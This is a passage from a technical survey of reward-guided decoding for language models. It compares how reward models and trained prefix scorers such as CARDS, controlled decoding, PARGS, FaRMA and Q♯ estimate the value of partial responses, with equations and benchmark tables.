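A more direct test is to use the reward model to score only the first half of each response. Nikulkov (2026), in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, did this at Meta with seven base models, six from the Qwen3 family and one Llama. The training data came from Skywork-Reward-Preference-80K, a public set of preference pairs, with a tenth held out for testing. For each test pair, Nikulkov compared the reward model's outputs at the middle token of each response and counted how often the preferred response had the higher output. In these networks, later tokens cannot affect the output at an earlier position, so the output at the middle token depends only on the first half.

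The table gives the percentage of pairs ranked correctly. "Coherent" refers to Nikulkov's modified training, temporally coherent reward modeling.

| Base model | Standard, first half | Standard, full response | Coherent, first half | Coherent, full response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 48.0 | 83.9 | 63.5 | 84.2 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 52.3 | 86.5 | 57.6 | 86.5 |
| Qwen3 4B | 50.4 | 90.3 | 78.1 | 89.7 |
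| Qwen3 8B | 52.0 | 90.3 | 74.3 | 90.4 |
| Qwen3 14B | 60.1 | 93.2 | 88.7 | 93.6 |
| Qwen3 32B | 60.1 | 93.5 | 88.9 | 93.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.1 | 92.6 | 84.7 | 92.5 |

Guessing would score 50 percent. Five of the seven standard models scored within about two points of that, and the two largest reached 60. Differences of a point or two mean little, since another standard run with Llama 3.1 8B scored 53.4. The pattern also isn't limited to one dataset. Nikulkov trained standard models on HH-RLHF, Skywork and a third preference dataset, UltraFeedback, and tested each model on all three. The nine accuracies at the half-way point ranged from 48.9 to 53.8 percent.

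The "coherent" columns show that the first half of a response contains information about which response is better, and that standard training failed to teach the models to use it. With the same data and architecture, the modified models extracted far more from the same half-responses, while their accuracy on full responses barely changed. For these models, then, the theorem describes something close to what happens.

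### Two extra loss terms

Nikulkov's modification adds two penalties to the Bradley-Terry loss for each response in a pair:

$$a_1\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\big(r(x,y_{\le t}) - \overline{r(x,y)}\big)^2 \;+\; a_2\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\big(r(x,y_{\le t}) - \overline{r(x,y_{\le t+1})}\big)^2$$

The bars mark numbers held fixed as targets during training. The first penalty pulls each prefix score toward the final score of the response it came from. Many responses can share a prefix, and the mean of their final scores is the number with the lowest average squared distance from them, so minimizing this penalty makes the prefix score an expected final reward. The second penalty pulls each score toward the score one token later. Working backward from the end shows that it has the same solution. Reinforcement learning uses both kinds of target to train value estimates. Nikulkov set $a_1 = 0.01$ and $a_2 = 0.1$.

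In tests on Llama 3.1 8B, the first penalty accounted for much of the improvement. Used alone at a weight of 0.01, it raised accuracy at the half-way point to 77.9 percent, while the second penalty alone needed a weight of 1 to reach 75.5 percent. Too high a weight on either penalty lowers accuracy on complete responses. With the first penalty at a weight of 1 and the targets fixed, that accuracy dropped to 72.8 percent. The appendix tables show 83.8 percent at the same weight when the targets were free to move, which contradicts Nikulkov's claim that fixing the targets protects accuracy on complete responses.

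In one example, a response to a request for the first ten Fibonacci numbers lists 10 where 8 should be. The standard reward model's scores fluctuate from token to token. The modified model's score drops sharply at the wrong number and partly recovers as later numbers are correct.

The resulting score is close to the base-policy value, but it averages over the continuations in the training data, and the base model being steered may continue the same prefix differently. The reward model also did not use all the information in the text, since when a prefix scored high, the finished text tended to score even higher.

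Picking the preferred of two responses from their first halves is also easier than steering decoding. The two halves come from separately written responses, which may differ in tone, format and detail as well as in how good they will be when finished. A decoder compares continuations of one shared prefix, which differ much less. It also selects text based on the scores, so it will favor prefixes whose scores are too high.

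Nikulkov tested the modified model in PPO training and in finding errors in mathematical reasoning, but not in guided decoding. In PPO, a frozen copy supplied the value estimate and gave comparable results with 27 percent less peak memory. This is a lenient test because PPO, at the settings used, subtracts the value estimate from the final reward only to reduce noise. A poor estimate therefore doesn't change the average direction of training, whereas in decoding it leads directly to the wrong token.

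### Scoring at natural breaks

Li, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Cascade Reward Sampling for Efficient Decoding-Time Alignment*, take a more favorable view of ordinary reward models, arguing that their scores are reliable as long as the text stops at the end of a semantic unit. The next token is usually easy to predict within a phrase but harder to predict at the start of a new one, so their method, CARDS, ends a segment when the entropy of the base model's next-token distribution exceeds a threshold.

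The base model proposes a segment, the reward model scores the text up to its end, and CARDS accepts the segment with probability

$$\min\Big\{1,\ \exp\big((r(x,y_{\le t}) - \theta_t)/\eta\big)\Big\}$$

If CARDS rejects the segment, the base model writes another. Li and colleagues used $\eta = 0.7$, so CARDS accepts 24 percent of segments that score one point below the threshold $\theta_t$. The threshold rises as the response gets longer. Most responses have five to ten segments.

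Using LLaMA-7B and HH-RLHF, Li and colleagues found that reward accuracy at these breaks was close to accuracy on full responses and higher than with fixed-length segments. Scores at these breaks also correlated strongly with final scores, more strongly than scores at fixed intervals did. In their graphs, the correlation strengthens as the prefix grows from a quarter to three quarters of the response. One graph compares the full response with the same response minus its last segment, and a high correlation there is unsurprising because the two texts are nearly identical.

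Li and colleagues conclude that the reward model approximates the base-policy value at these breaks, but they also find that scores rise on average as prefixes get longer, which is why their threshold rises too. These findings conflict. Across many responses written by the base model, the average base-policy value must be the same at every position, because each value is the average of the values one token later. The scores must therefore contain an error that depends on length. This error does no harm when a decoder compares prefixes of equal length, but it makes a raw score unreliable as a forecast. The acceptance rule also exponentiates the score, whereas the exact rule exponentiates the soft value.

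In the CARDS paper's tests, CARDS beat ARGS with much less computation. For a 128-token response by LLaMA-7B, ARGS with 40 candidates per step needed 5,120 reward evaluations, while CARDS needed about 39. The average reward was 8.30 for CARDS, 7.85 for ARGS and 5.80 for the unsteered model. With Mistral-7B as the base model, cutting at every period gave slightly better ratings than cutting by uncertainty but required more computation. The benefit seems to come from stopping at a natural break, regardless of how the decoder finds it.

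Higher reward did not always mean better text. With Mistral-7B, CARDS earned an average reward of 12.49 and ARGS 8.85, but GPT-4 rated them 7.65 and 7.57 out of 10. Li and colleagues then scored the Mistral outputs with the LLaMA reward model. CARDS's lead over the unsteered model shrank from 7.4 points to 0.09, and ARGS scored 2.05, below the unsteered model's 6.05. When the two models swapped roles, both methods stayed ahead of the unsteered model, so the advantage doesn't always disappear. But the Mistral results show that the average rewards in these papers can reflect the quirks of the reward model used for steering.

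### Dropping weak candidates early

Best-of-N spends most of its computation on responses it will discard. *Fast Best-of-N Decoding via Speculative Rejection* (Sun, Haider and colleagues, 2024) uses the scores of unfinished responses to discard them sooner. The method starts with far more responses (for instance, 5,000) than one GPU has the memory to finish. Whenever memory is about to run out, it scores all the unfinished responses, drops a fixed fraction with the lowest scores and continues the rest. It returns the finished response with the highest reward.

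Sun and colleagues' main example is a prompt asking how to steal money from someone's bank account. A response that opened with a refusal had a partial score of 2.92 and a final score of 8.19. One that began to explain how hackers work had a partial score of −1.88 and a final score of −0.50. Across 1,000 responses by Llama-3-8B-Instruct, they found a "substantial correlation" between the scores after 256 tokens and the final scores. If they had known in advance the 256-token score of the response that would finish highest, they could have stopped every response below that score and saved about 85.5 percent of the tokens.

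This prompt is unusually favorable to speculative rejection because a refusal is visible in the first sentence. The method also worked on AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions, where ordinary best-of-N needed between 16 and 32 GPUs to reach the reward that speculative rejection obtained with one.

By contrast, *TreeBoN* (2024), which combines best-of-N with tree search, reports little correlation between partial and final scores for longer responses, even when the partial text stopped at the end of a semantic unit. It tested responses of more than 128 tokens, the limit in the CARDS experiments, and took the partial scores a third of the way through.

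### Why the findings differ

Some of the disagreement is about how much accuracy is enough. If partial and final scores follow a joint normal distribution with correlation $\rho$, the partial scores put two responses in the right order with probability

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin \rho}{\pi}$$

A correlation of 0.3 between partial and final scores gives a pairwise accuracy of just under 60 percent, about what Nikulkov's largest standard models reach halfway through a response. Partial scores this accurate would be a poor way to choose between two responses, but they are useful for filtering a large batch. Keeping the top tenth would raise the average final score of the survivors by about half a standard deviation. Speculative rejection can therefore benefit from scores that look close to useless in a pairwise test. It also suffers less from a bad partial score than ARGS does, because it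 loses only one candidate among many and makes its final choice from complete responses, whereas ARGS is committed to every token it picks.

The studies also differ in what they compare partial scores with. Sun and colleagues use the same reward model's final score, so any bias the model has toward a certain style raises the correlation. Nikulkov uses the recorded preferences. This difference can't fully explain the studies' differing results, because Li and colleagues also measured accuracy against human choices. They and Nikulkov both used HH-RLHF, on which Nikulkov's standard model was 53.3 percent accurate halfway through a response and 72.2 percent accurate on full responses.

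That contrast is most likely due to where the text stops. Nikulkov's half-way point can fall anywhere, including the middle of a phrase, and the scores of standard reward models swing widely between neighboring tokens. For Llama 3.1 8B, the mean squared change from one token to the next was 9.18, or typically about 3 points. The modified training cut it to 0.06, or about a quarter of a point. If the score depends that much on the last token, two responses cut at arbitrary places will rank almost at random. Text that stops at the end of a sentence looks more like a short finished response, which is what the reward model learned to score. Differences between the reward models could also contribute, and testing the same reward model at both kinds of stopping point would separate the two explanations.

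Response length also matters. With a limit of 128 tokens, a few segments already make up much of the response, so less can go wrong afterward. This would explain the weaker correlations in *TreeBoN*, where responses were longer and two thirds of the text had yet to be generated.

ARGS uses the scores where they are least reliable. Its candidates differ only in their last token, so their true values are usually close, but that token can change a standard reward model's score by several points. At $w = 1.5$, a spurious difference of 3 points multiplies the odds between two tokens by about 90. This figure is only a rough guide, because reward scales vary between models and Nikulkov measured changes along a response, not between rival tokens. Restricting the choice to the $k$ most probable tokens keeps the text readable but doesn't make the ranking among them more accurate.

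## Training models to predict the final reward from a prefix

Reward models trained on finished responses score unfinished ones unreliably, so several groups train a separate network, called a prefix scorer, to predict from a prefix how good the finished response will be. The network can predict the average final reward, the chance of beating another response, the highest reward achievable from that prefix, or the full distribution of rewards.

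### Learning from final rewards or from the next prediction

In controlled decoding, Mudgal and colleagues use two methods to train the scorer $V_\theta$, a network with weights $\theta$, to estimate the base-policy value.

In Monte Carlo training, the base model writes a response, the reward model scores it, and that one score becomes the target for every prefix of the response:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MC}} = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\frac12\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(V_\theta(x,y_{\le t}) - r(x,y)\big)^2\right]$$

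As with Nikulkov's first penalty, the best prediction is the average of the targets, which is 0.3 for the opening "Certainly! It arrives at" in the train example. Individual targets are noisy, so estimating that 0.3 with a standard error of 0.05 would take about 84 responses with the same opening. Beyond the first few tokens, almost every sampled prefix is unique and has only one target, so the network has to generalize across similar prefixes.

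Temporal-difference training replaces the final reward with the scorer's own predictions one token later, averaged over the base model's next-token probabilities:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{TD}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac12\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(V_\theta(x,y_{\le t}) - \bar v_t\big)^2\right]$$

$$v_t = \begin{cases} \sum_z \pi_{\text{ref}}(z\mid x,y_{\le t})\,V_\theta(x,y_{\le t},z) & \text{if the response is unfinished} \\ r(x,y) & \text{if } y_t \text{ ends the response} \end{cases}$$

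The bar again marks a number that training holds fixed. If the scorer already rates the two openings in the train example at 0.3 and 0.9, the target for the prompt is $0.6 \times 0.3 + 0.4 \times 0.9 = 0.54$, with no noise from sampling an opening. But the true reward enters only at the last token, so it affects earlier predictions only through repeated updates, which also spread errors from later predictions to earlier ones.

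The two methods also need different data. Monte Carlo targets are correct only if the base model wrote the continuation. The temporal-difference target averages over the base model's next tokens, so the responses can come from any source, as long as the developer can obtain the base model's probabilities.

Value augmented sampling, or VAS (Han and colleagues, 2024), closely resembles controlled decoding. Both methods sample from the base model, take rewards from a model trained on complete responses, and use temporal differences to learn an estimate $V_\theta$ of the base policy's value. Both then multiply each token's base-model probability by $\exp(V_\theta/\eta)$.

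In Mudgal and colleagues' experiments with PaLM 2-XXS, the benefit of token-by-token steering depended on the reward. When the reward was response length, steering gave a better trade-off between reward and KL divergence than several fine-tuning methods, including DPO, which trains the model directly on comparisons. It brought little improvement in helpful and harmless dialogue. The same scorers helped much more when used to choose between blocks of several tokens.

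One of their checks suggests why dialogue was harder. A finished response has no future to predict, so a good scorer should rank finished responses as the reward model does. On 1,500 test pairs from HH-RLHF, the reward model picked the preferred response 71 percent of the time and the two scorers only 63 percent. Even with no uncertainty about how a response would end, the scorers had lost much of the reward model's ability to identify the preferred one. Mudgal and colleagues suspect that noise in the training data caused the gap.

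### Comparing prefixes

The 2024 paper that proved that prefix scores can be arbitrary also proposed a remedy, PARGS. It cuts both responses in a comparison to the same length $i$ and applies the Bradley-Terry loss to what remains:

$$\mathcal{L}_i = -\sum_{(x,y_w,y_l)\in\mathcal{D}} \log\sigma\big(V_\theta(x,y_{w,\le i}) - V_\theta(x,y_{l,\le i})\big)$$

Training a scorer on prefixes of responses from a preference dataset requires no sampling from the base model, but it assumes that people who prefer one response to another would also prefer its opening. With enough data and a flexible network, the difference between two prefix scores becomes the log-odds that, in the dataset, a response beginning with the first prefix is preferred to one beginning with the second.

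Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation*, show how this can mislead. Suppose the best response to a prompt is preferred to a rival, but the rival is preferred to two poor responses that share the best one's opening. The shared opening is then preferred in only one of three comparisons, so PARGS gives it a score $\log 2$ (about 0.69) lower than the rival's opening, even though it leads to the best response.

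The resulting decoder also has an unusual form. For each length $i$, let $\pi_i$ be the distribution over texts of that length that best balances the PARGS score against the KL penalty, so that $\pi_i(y_{\le i}\mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{\le i}\mid x)\exp(V_\theta(x,y_{\le i})/\eta)$. The PARGS rule for the next token then satisfies

$$\pi_{\text{PARGS}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t}) \propto \frac{\pi_t(y_{\le t}\mid x)}{\pi_{t-1}(y_{<t}\mid x)}$$

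An ordinary conditional probability is also a ratio, but its numerator and denominator come from the same distribution. Here they come from separate distributions, and the one for 11-token texts may give an opening a different probability than the one for 10-token texts. The two distributions agree on openings only when the scores meet the consistency condition from the section on prefix values, which the PARGS loss does not enforce.

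### Rewards built from token probabilities

GenARM, the method of Xu and colleagues, uses a second language model $\pi_r$ as the reward model and defines the reward of a response as its log-probability:

$$r(x,y) = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\log\pi_r(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

Training still compares complete responses. The decoder multiplies each token's base-model probability by $\pi_r(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})^{1/\eta}$, and one forward pass of $\pi_r$ gives this factor for every token in the vocabulary. Prefix scores are also no longer arbitrary. Because next-token probabilities must sum to one at every position, the probabilities of all complete responses determine the score of every token.

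But these token scores are not changes in soft value. If $\pi_r$ fits the rewards perfectly, its probability for a complete response is proportional to $\exp(r)$, and its probability for a prefix is proportional to the sum of $\exp(r)$ over all responses that start with that prefix. This sum grows with the number of possible endings, even if the base model rarely writes them.

For example, suppose a left branch has one ending worth 0.1, a right branch has two endings worth 0, and the base model picks each branch half the time. $\pi_r$ gives the right branch a probability of 64 percent. With $\eta = 0.1$, the decoder then goes right 99.7 percent of the time, where the reward is 0. A real reward model is trained on far too few comparisons to reach this solution, and starting from the weights of a trained language model would also push it toward a different one. The example therefore shows a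 flaw in the ideal target that may matter less in practice.

Comparing a fine-tuned model with the original gives a score without this flaw. Rafailov and colleagues showed that if the tuning solved the KL-penalized problem exactly, $\eta$ times the log-ratio of the two models' next-token probabilities would equal the change in soft value. Alignment-Aware Decoding (2025) scores tokens by this log-ratio, so it needs a fine-tuned model but no separate scorer.

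The ratio contains soft values for the $\eta$ used in tuning. Multiplying the base model's probabilities by the ratio once gives back the tuned model. Raising the ratio to a higher power steers harder, but the soft values are still those for the original $\eta$. In the two-branch tree, suppose a developer tunes a model at $\eta = 1$ and then raises the ratio to the tenth power to imitate $\eta = 0.1$. The decoder goes left 54 percent of the time, compared with 0.25 percent under the exact rule for $\eta = 0.1$.

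### The best-case target

FaRMA (Faster Reward Model for Alignment), a 2025 method by Rashid and colleagues, aims to estimate the best-case value of a prefix. They motivate it with an example in which controlled decoding favors the wrong prefix for reaching the best response. After one prefix, the base model writes a response worth 6 half the time and a response worth −6 the other half. After another, it always writes a response worth 4. Controlled decoding favors the second prefix because the base-policy values are 0 and 4. The best-case values are 6 and 4, so ranking by them favors the first.

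PARGS would give the two prefixes nearly equal scores. If the base model writes the responses and labelers choose between them as the Bradley-Terry model predicts, the first prefix wins 44 percent of comparisons. Its score is only 0.24 lower than the second's, because PARGS measures how often a prefix wins and not by how much.

From this example, Rashid and colleagues conclude that a prefix value should depend only on the reward. They argue that it makes no sense to improve the base model using a value that depends on that same model. The best-case value is the right one for finding the single highest-scoring response, and it doesn't depend on what the base model tends to generate. But their argument about improvement is wrong, because a value that depends on the base model can be used to improve it. A standard way to improve a policy in reinforcement learning is to measure how well it does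 after each possible action, then favor the actions with better results. Base-policy guidance does this, and with accurate values it never does worse on average than the base model, even after the penalty.

Under a KL penalty, the value has to depend on the base model because the penalty does. Suppose the base model reaches the ending worth 6 with probability $p$. Steering toward that ending almost every time adds about $\log(1/p)$ to the divergence, so the soft value of the first prefix is approximately

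$$6 - \eta\log(1/p)$$

With $p = 0.5$, this exceeds 4 as long as $\eta$ is below about 2.96, so at moderate penalties the example counts against base-policy values. But the base model still matters, because with $\eta = 1$ the first prefix is better only if the base model produces the good ending more than about 13.5 percent of the time. The table shows the case where it does so once in a thousand attempts.

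| Value, with η = 1 | First prefix, p = 0.5 | First prefix, p = 0.001 | Second prefix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base-policy | 0 | −5.99 | 4 |
| Soft | 5.31 | −0.90 | 4 |
| Best-case | 6 | 6 | 4 |

The best-case value overrates the first prefix when its good ending is hard to find. If both prefixes are equally likely, a decoder that uses best-case values at $\eta = 1$ chooses the first prefix 88 percent of the time. With perfect guidance afterward, it could still reach the ending worth 6, but only by diverging heavily from the base model. If the decoder considers only the base model's ten most probable tokens, as ARGS does in some tests, and the token needed to reach that ending is not among them, the average reward is −4.8, compared with −1.0 for the base model alone.

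FaRMA's decoder adds the next token's base-model log-probability to the weighted score. This penalizes an unlikely next token, but the scorer does not account for unlikely tokens needed later. A developer may not have to retrain a scorer for every base model. Mudgal and colleagues paired a scorer trained on PaLM 2-XXS with two larger PaLM 2 models, and it performed about as well as best-of-N. Related models probably continue the same prefix in similar ways.

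### Learning a maximum

To train FaRMA, Rashid and colleagues alternate between the Bradley-Terry loss on complete responses and a temporal-difference loss that contains a maximum:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\max} = \frac12\Big[V_\theta(x,y_{\le t}) - \max_z V_\theta(x,y_{\le t},z)\Big]^2$$

If the scorer met this condition at every prefix, applying the maximum repeatedly to the end of the response would give each prefix the score of its best completion. With unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible network, a prefix of the best response provably scores at least as high as any other prefix. This guarantee is weak because a scorer that gave every unfinished prefix the same high score would also meet it. Best-case values also tend to be close together.

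Taking the maximum also tends to cause overestimation, because the highest of many noisy predictions is likely to be one that is too high. If 50,000 tokens had the same true value and independent errors with the same spread, the highest prediction would be about four standard deviations too high on average. Real errors are correlated, which reduces the effect, but each step backward can add to the overestimate. The training prefixes also come only from preferred responses, while the maximum covers every token in the vocabulary, including many that never follow these prefixes in the data.

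FaRMA still did well in small tests. On 100 Reddit summaries by Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, its average reward was 2.05, compared with 1.56 for PARGS, 1.46 for ARGS, 1.15 for controlled decoding and 0.98 for the unsteered model, with standard errors of 0.15 to 0.19. On 50 dialogues by Pythia-2.8B, it averaged 1.80, between CARDS at 1.92 and PARGS at 1.63, with both differences within the noise. FaRMA differs from controlled decoding in its training data and loss as well as its target, so these results don't establish that the best-case target caused the improvement over controlled decoding.

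The gain in speed is clearer. FaRMA averaged 2.99 seconds per summary, while existing methods averaged 19.4. Its network takes the prefix and scores every possible next token in one pass, but the ARGS reward model needs a separate pass for each candidate. ARGS made about 597 reward-model calls per summary, compared with 53 for FaRMA.

This saving comes from the output layer, which a scorer trained on any target could have. Rashid and colleagues counted about 603 calls for controlled decoding too, but Mudgal and colleagues describe their scorer as needing one call per generated token. The difference in speed between FaRMA and controlled decoding therefore seems to come from how Rashid and colleagues implemented controlled decoding.

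The faster layer may reduce accuracy somewhat. When Zhou and colleagues compared the two designs on mathematics problems, the network that read each candidate token separately scored about one percentage point higher. They suggest that it benefits from doing more computation per token.

### Learning the whole distribution of rewards

Q♯, the method of Zhou and colleagues, trains a network to predict the distribution of final rewards when the base model completes a prefix. The decoder can calculate the soft value at any steering strength $\eta$ from this distribution, so the network does not need retraining when $\eta$ changes. For general rewards, the network can predict a probability for each of several bins that cover the reward range.

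For right-or-wrong answers, the distribution is a single number, the probability $\hat p$ of a correct answer. Training minimizes the cross-entropy

$$-r\log\hat p - (1-r)\log(1-\hat p)$$

where $r$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

Q♯ also changes where the training prefixes come from. A scorer trained only on the base model's text may be inaccurate on the prefixes that steering produces. Zhou and colleagues therefore let the current steered decoder write up to a random point, then have the base model finish the response. The prefix is then one the decoder might encounter, and the reward is a correct sample from the distribution they want to learn because the base model wrote the ending. They add these examples to the dataset, retrain the scorer and repeat. Accuracy stopped improving much after two rounds.

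Finding a path through a star graph shows how much a prefix scorer can help when success depends on the first step. A star graph has several paths leading out from a central node. The model is given the graph's edges, a starting node and a goal node, and has to write out the path from start to goal. Ordinary next-token training teaches the model to pick a path at random and follow it to the end, so with five paths it succeeds a fifth of the time. Q♯ and controlled decoding came close to perfect accuracy on new graphs, while REINFORCE, a reinforcement learning method that updates the model's weights, did no better than choosing at random. Because the reward is 0 or 1, Q♯ and controlled decoding should rank the first steps in the same order.

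Zhou and colleagues then tested both on GSM8K, a set of grade-school arithmetic problems, and on 500 harder competition problems from MATH. A scorer built from Llama 3.2 1B guided 8-billion-parameter base models. The table gives the percentage of problems answered correctly with a single response and the KL divergence from the base model.

| Test and base model | Unsteered | Controlled decoding | Q♯ | KL, controlled decoding | KL, Q♯ |
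|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Llama 3 8B | 69.1 | 77.8 | 78.4 | 6.39 | 2.65 |
| GSM8K, Llama 3.1 8B | 82.9 | 84.5 | 85.1 | 7.43 | 3.67 |
| MATH, Llama 3 8B | 25.4 | 24.9 | 27.1 | 15.27 | 7.14 |
| MATH, Llama 3.1 8B | 43.9 | 45.3 | 46.7 | 26.8 | 8.69 |

Q♯ is more accurate in all four rows, but only slightly. With 500 problems, an accuracy near 46 percent has a standard error of about 2.2 points, so the lead of 1.4 points for Llama 3.1 on MATH could be due to chance. The lead may also come more from training than from the choice of value. On the validation problems, replacing the cross-entropy with a squared error lowered Q♯'s accuracy by 0.9 points on GSM8K and 2.0 on MATH, and leaving out the second round of data lowered it by about another point. Zhou and colleagues describe controlled decoding as using a squared error and a fixed dataset, so if their baseline did both, these differences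 alone could explain the gap.

The difference in divergence is much larger and fits the theory, since base-policy guidance can steer much too strongly when the reward is 0 or 1. When Zhou and colleagues strengthened the guidance on GSM8K, the divergence of controlled decoding rose steeply and its accuracy eventually dropped below that of the unsteered model. Q♯ was less sensitive to guidance strength and reached higher accuracy at the same divergence.

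These gains are all small compared with what accurate values would allow. At $\eta = 0.1$, the setting Zhou and colleagues used, the exact rule multiplies a token's probability by $1 + 22{,}025\,p$, where $p$ is the success probability after that token. Unless $p$ is tiny, this is almost proportional to $p$, so Q♯ behaves much like FUDGE and is meant to reproduce the base model's correct answers. With exact values, the decoder would solve a problem 96 percent of the time even if the base model solved it only once in a thousand attempts. The gain for Llama 3.1 on MATH was 2.8 points. The experiments also restricted sampling with a temperature and top-p, but most of the shortfall must come from errors in the scorer.

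The same network was far more useful for scoring finished responses. Using it to pick the best of eight responses from the unsteered Llama 3.1 8B raised accuracy on MATH from 43.9 to 54.0 percent, though this required generating all eight. Picking from eight steered responses gave the same accuracy. A majority vote over eight unsteered answers reached 57.0 percent without any scorer.

A small scorer can still improve the accuracy of a much larger model. The 1B scorer raised Llama 3.1 70B from 60.6 to 63.1 percent on MATH, and a 3B scorer raised it to 64.1 percent.

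### Tests against ordinary reward models

A purpose-built scorer should at least outperform the ordinary reward models used in ARGS. Two studies published in 2026 disagree on whether it does.

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment*, tested controlled decoding and ARGS on prompts from two preference datasets, HH-RLHF and SHP. With Qwen3-8B, controlled decoding raised the average reward, but by less than ARGS did. With Llama3-8B-Instruct, controlled decoding gave no improvement on either dataset, so they left it out of the comparisons for that model. ARGS improved the same model considerably on both datasets, so steering could clearly help it.

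The other study, *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering*, trained a scorer on final rewards with a separate target for every prefix, as Monte Carlo training does. It used 100 harmful requests from HEx-PHI and 100 general instructions from AlpacaEval. The table gives average rewards, which are comparable only within a row.

| Study and base model | Test | Unsteered | ARGS | Trained scorer |
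|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, Qwen3-8B | HH-RLHF | 2.76 | 3.23 | 3.09 |
| Same | SHP | 2.95 | 3.26 | 3.10 |
| Wang and colleagues, Llama3-8B-Instruct | HH-RLHF | −0.24 | 1.87 | no gain |
| Same | SHP | 1.62 | 2.97 | no gain |
| Sparse Junction Steering, Qwen3-1.7B | HEx-PHI | −6.47 | −3.51 | 12.99 |
| Same | AlpacaEval | 1.81 | −9.57 | 3.13 |
| Sparse Junction Steering, Llama-3.2-1B | HEx-PHI | −21.17 | −17.34 | −6.37 |
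| Same | AlpacaEval | −17.96 | −18.05 | −12.43 |

Each experiment's design favored the method that won. In the tests by Wang and colleagues, which ARGS won, ARGS used the same 8-billion-parameter reward model that later graded the responses, while the trained scorer worked from the base model's last hidden layer. In the Sparse Junction tests, which the trained scorer won, the scorer was a full network as large as the base model and was trained on targets from an 8-billion-parameter reward model. ARGS had to use a reward model matched to the size of the small base model, and a different reward model graded the responses. The results suggest that a large scorer trained with a strong reward model can beat ARGS and a small one may not, but no experiment varies only those factors.

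### Changing the reward before training

Wang and colleagues mainly propose transforming the rewards that the scorer learns from. They treat alignment as a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits to a move and the other responds. The first player announces a reward between 0 and a bound $B$, aiming for responses that do well on the user's true reward, which may differ from the announced one. The second player, the language model, maximizes the announced reward minus the KL penalty.

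They prove that the best announcement is $B$ for every response whose true reward is above a threshold and 0 for every response below it. The best threshold equals the average true reward that the model then earns. In experiments, they estimate this threshold for each prompt from ten responses by the base model and replace the sharp step with a smooth curve.

A sharp threshold turns every reward into a success or a failure, so the reversal in the two-branch tree can't occur. The bound determines which rewards count as successes. In the example with rewards of 6, −6 and 4, if both prefixes are equally likely, the threshold is above 4 when $B/\eta$ is greater than about 1.6. Only a reward of 6 then counts as a success, so the risky prefix scores higher. With a smaller bound, a reward of 4 also counts, and the safe prefix scores higher.

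With Qwen3-8B, the transformation raised the average reward of controlled decoding from 3.09 to 3.23 on HH-RLHF and from 3.10 to 3.37 on SHP. This brought it level with ordinary ARGS on HH-RLHF and slightly ahead on SHP. GPT-4 rated the new responses better than or tied with those of ordinary controlled decoding 69 percent of the time on HH-RLHF and 64 percent on SHP.

### Fitting the average and steering less often

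The Sparse Junction work makes two further changes. It first replaces the separate target for each prefix with a single target for the average prediction over the response:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{avg}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}V_\theta(x,y_{\le t}) - r(x,y)\right)^2\right]$$

The stated reason for the new loss is that giving every prefix the same target ignores how much each part contributed to the outcome. But with enough data, training each prefix separately on that target does lead to the right expected reward, while the new loss does not. For a three-token response worth 2, predictions of 2, 2 and 2 give a loss of zero, and so do predictions of 5, 1 and 0. The prediction for the finished response can always offset errors in the earlier ones, so the earlier scores are as arbitrary as those of an ordinary reward model.

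The new loss nevertheless performed better. With Qwen3-1.7B, it raised the average reward from 12.99 to 16.25 on HEx-PHI and from 3.13 to 5.53 on AlpacaEval, and it also improved both averages with Llama-3.2-1B. The scorer trained with separate targets gave nearly constant predictions after the first few tokens, while the new scorer's predictions varied throughout the response.

To test whether this variation was meaningful, the researchers inserted the phrase "Banana elephant purple." into held-out responses. When the phrase came halfway through a response, the new scorer rated it 4.8 standard deviations below the surrounding text in one set of tests, compared with 1.3 for the old scorer. At the very start of a response, the old scorer marked the phrase down more than the new one did.

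This test measures sensitivity to bad text, not accuracy in predicting the final reward. A response that contains nonsense still contains it a sentence later, so its expected reward should drop and mostly stay down. The test compares the inserted words with the text on both sides, which favors a scorer whose predictions recover as soon as the nonsense ends. The new loss may have trained a detector of local quality, which can be useful for choosing the next token even though its scores are not prefix values.

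The second change is to steer only some tokens. The decoder uses the scorer only when the entropy of the base model's next-token distribution exceeds a threshold. A threshold of about 1.0 worked best across the models tested. In natural-log units, that is the entropy of a choice among about 2.7 equally likely tokens. Steering between 20 and 80 percent of tokens generally gave the best results, and steering more sometimes lowered the reward. Steering the same share of tokens chosen at random worked less well.

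With exact soft values, skipping steering at some tokens could not improve the KL-penalized objective, because the exact rule already leaves the probabilities unchanged wherever the candidates have equal values. The benefit of steering less therefore suggests that the scores contain errors or don't match the steering strength. When the base model is nearly certain of the next token, changing the probabilities often gains little, and a scoring error can replace a sensible token with a bad one.

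Steering fewer tokens also saves computation. With ten candidates per step and a scorer as large as the base model, steering every token takes about ten times as much computation as ordinary generation. Steering about 20 percent of tokens matched best-of-8 in most tests with roughly a quarter of the computation. However, the researchers acknowledge that a model can be confident about a token that sends the response in the wrong direction, and the entropy rule then leaves that token unsteered.

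## Generating continuations before choosing

A decoder can also estimate the value of a prefix without training a scorer. It appends a candidate token, has a language model write the rest of the response, called a rollout, and gives the finished text to the reward model. The reward model scores only complete responses, which avoids the unreliable partial scores that ARGS depends on. The drawback is that the decoder generates a great deal of text that it then discards.

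### What a rollout measures

The simplest version generates one rollout per candidate and picks the candidate whose rollout has the highest reward. In the train example, the two openings lead to success 30 and 90 percent of the time, so this method picks the better one 80 percent of the time if it breaks ties at random. Most choices are much closer. If two tokens lead to success 50 and 55 percent of the time, the decoder needs about 540 rollouts for each to rank them correctly 95 percent of the time.

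When the decoder generates several rollouts per candidate, it also has to combine their rewards, and how it combines them determines which value it estimates. The plain average estimates the base-policy value, the exponential average estimates the soft value, and the highest reward approaches the best-case value from below.

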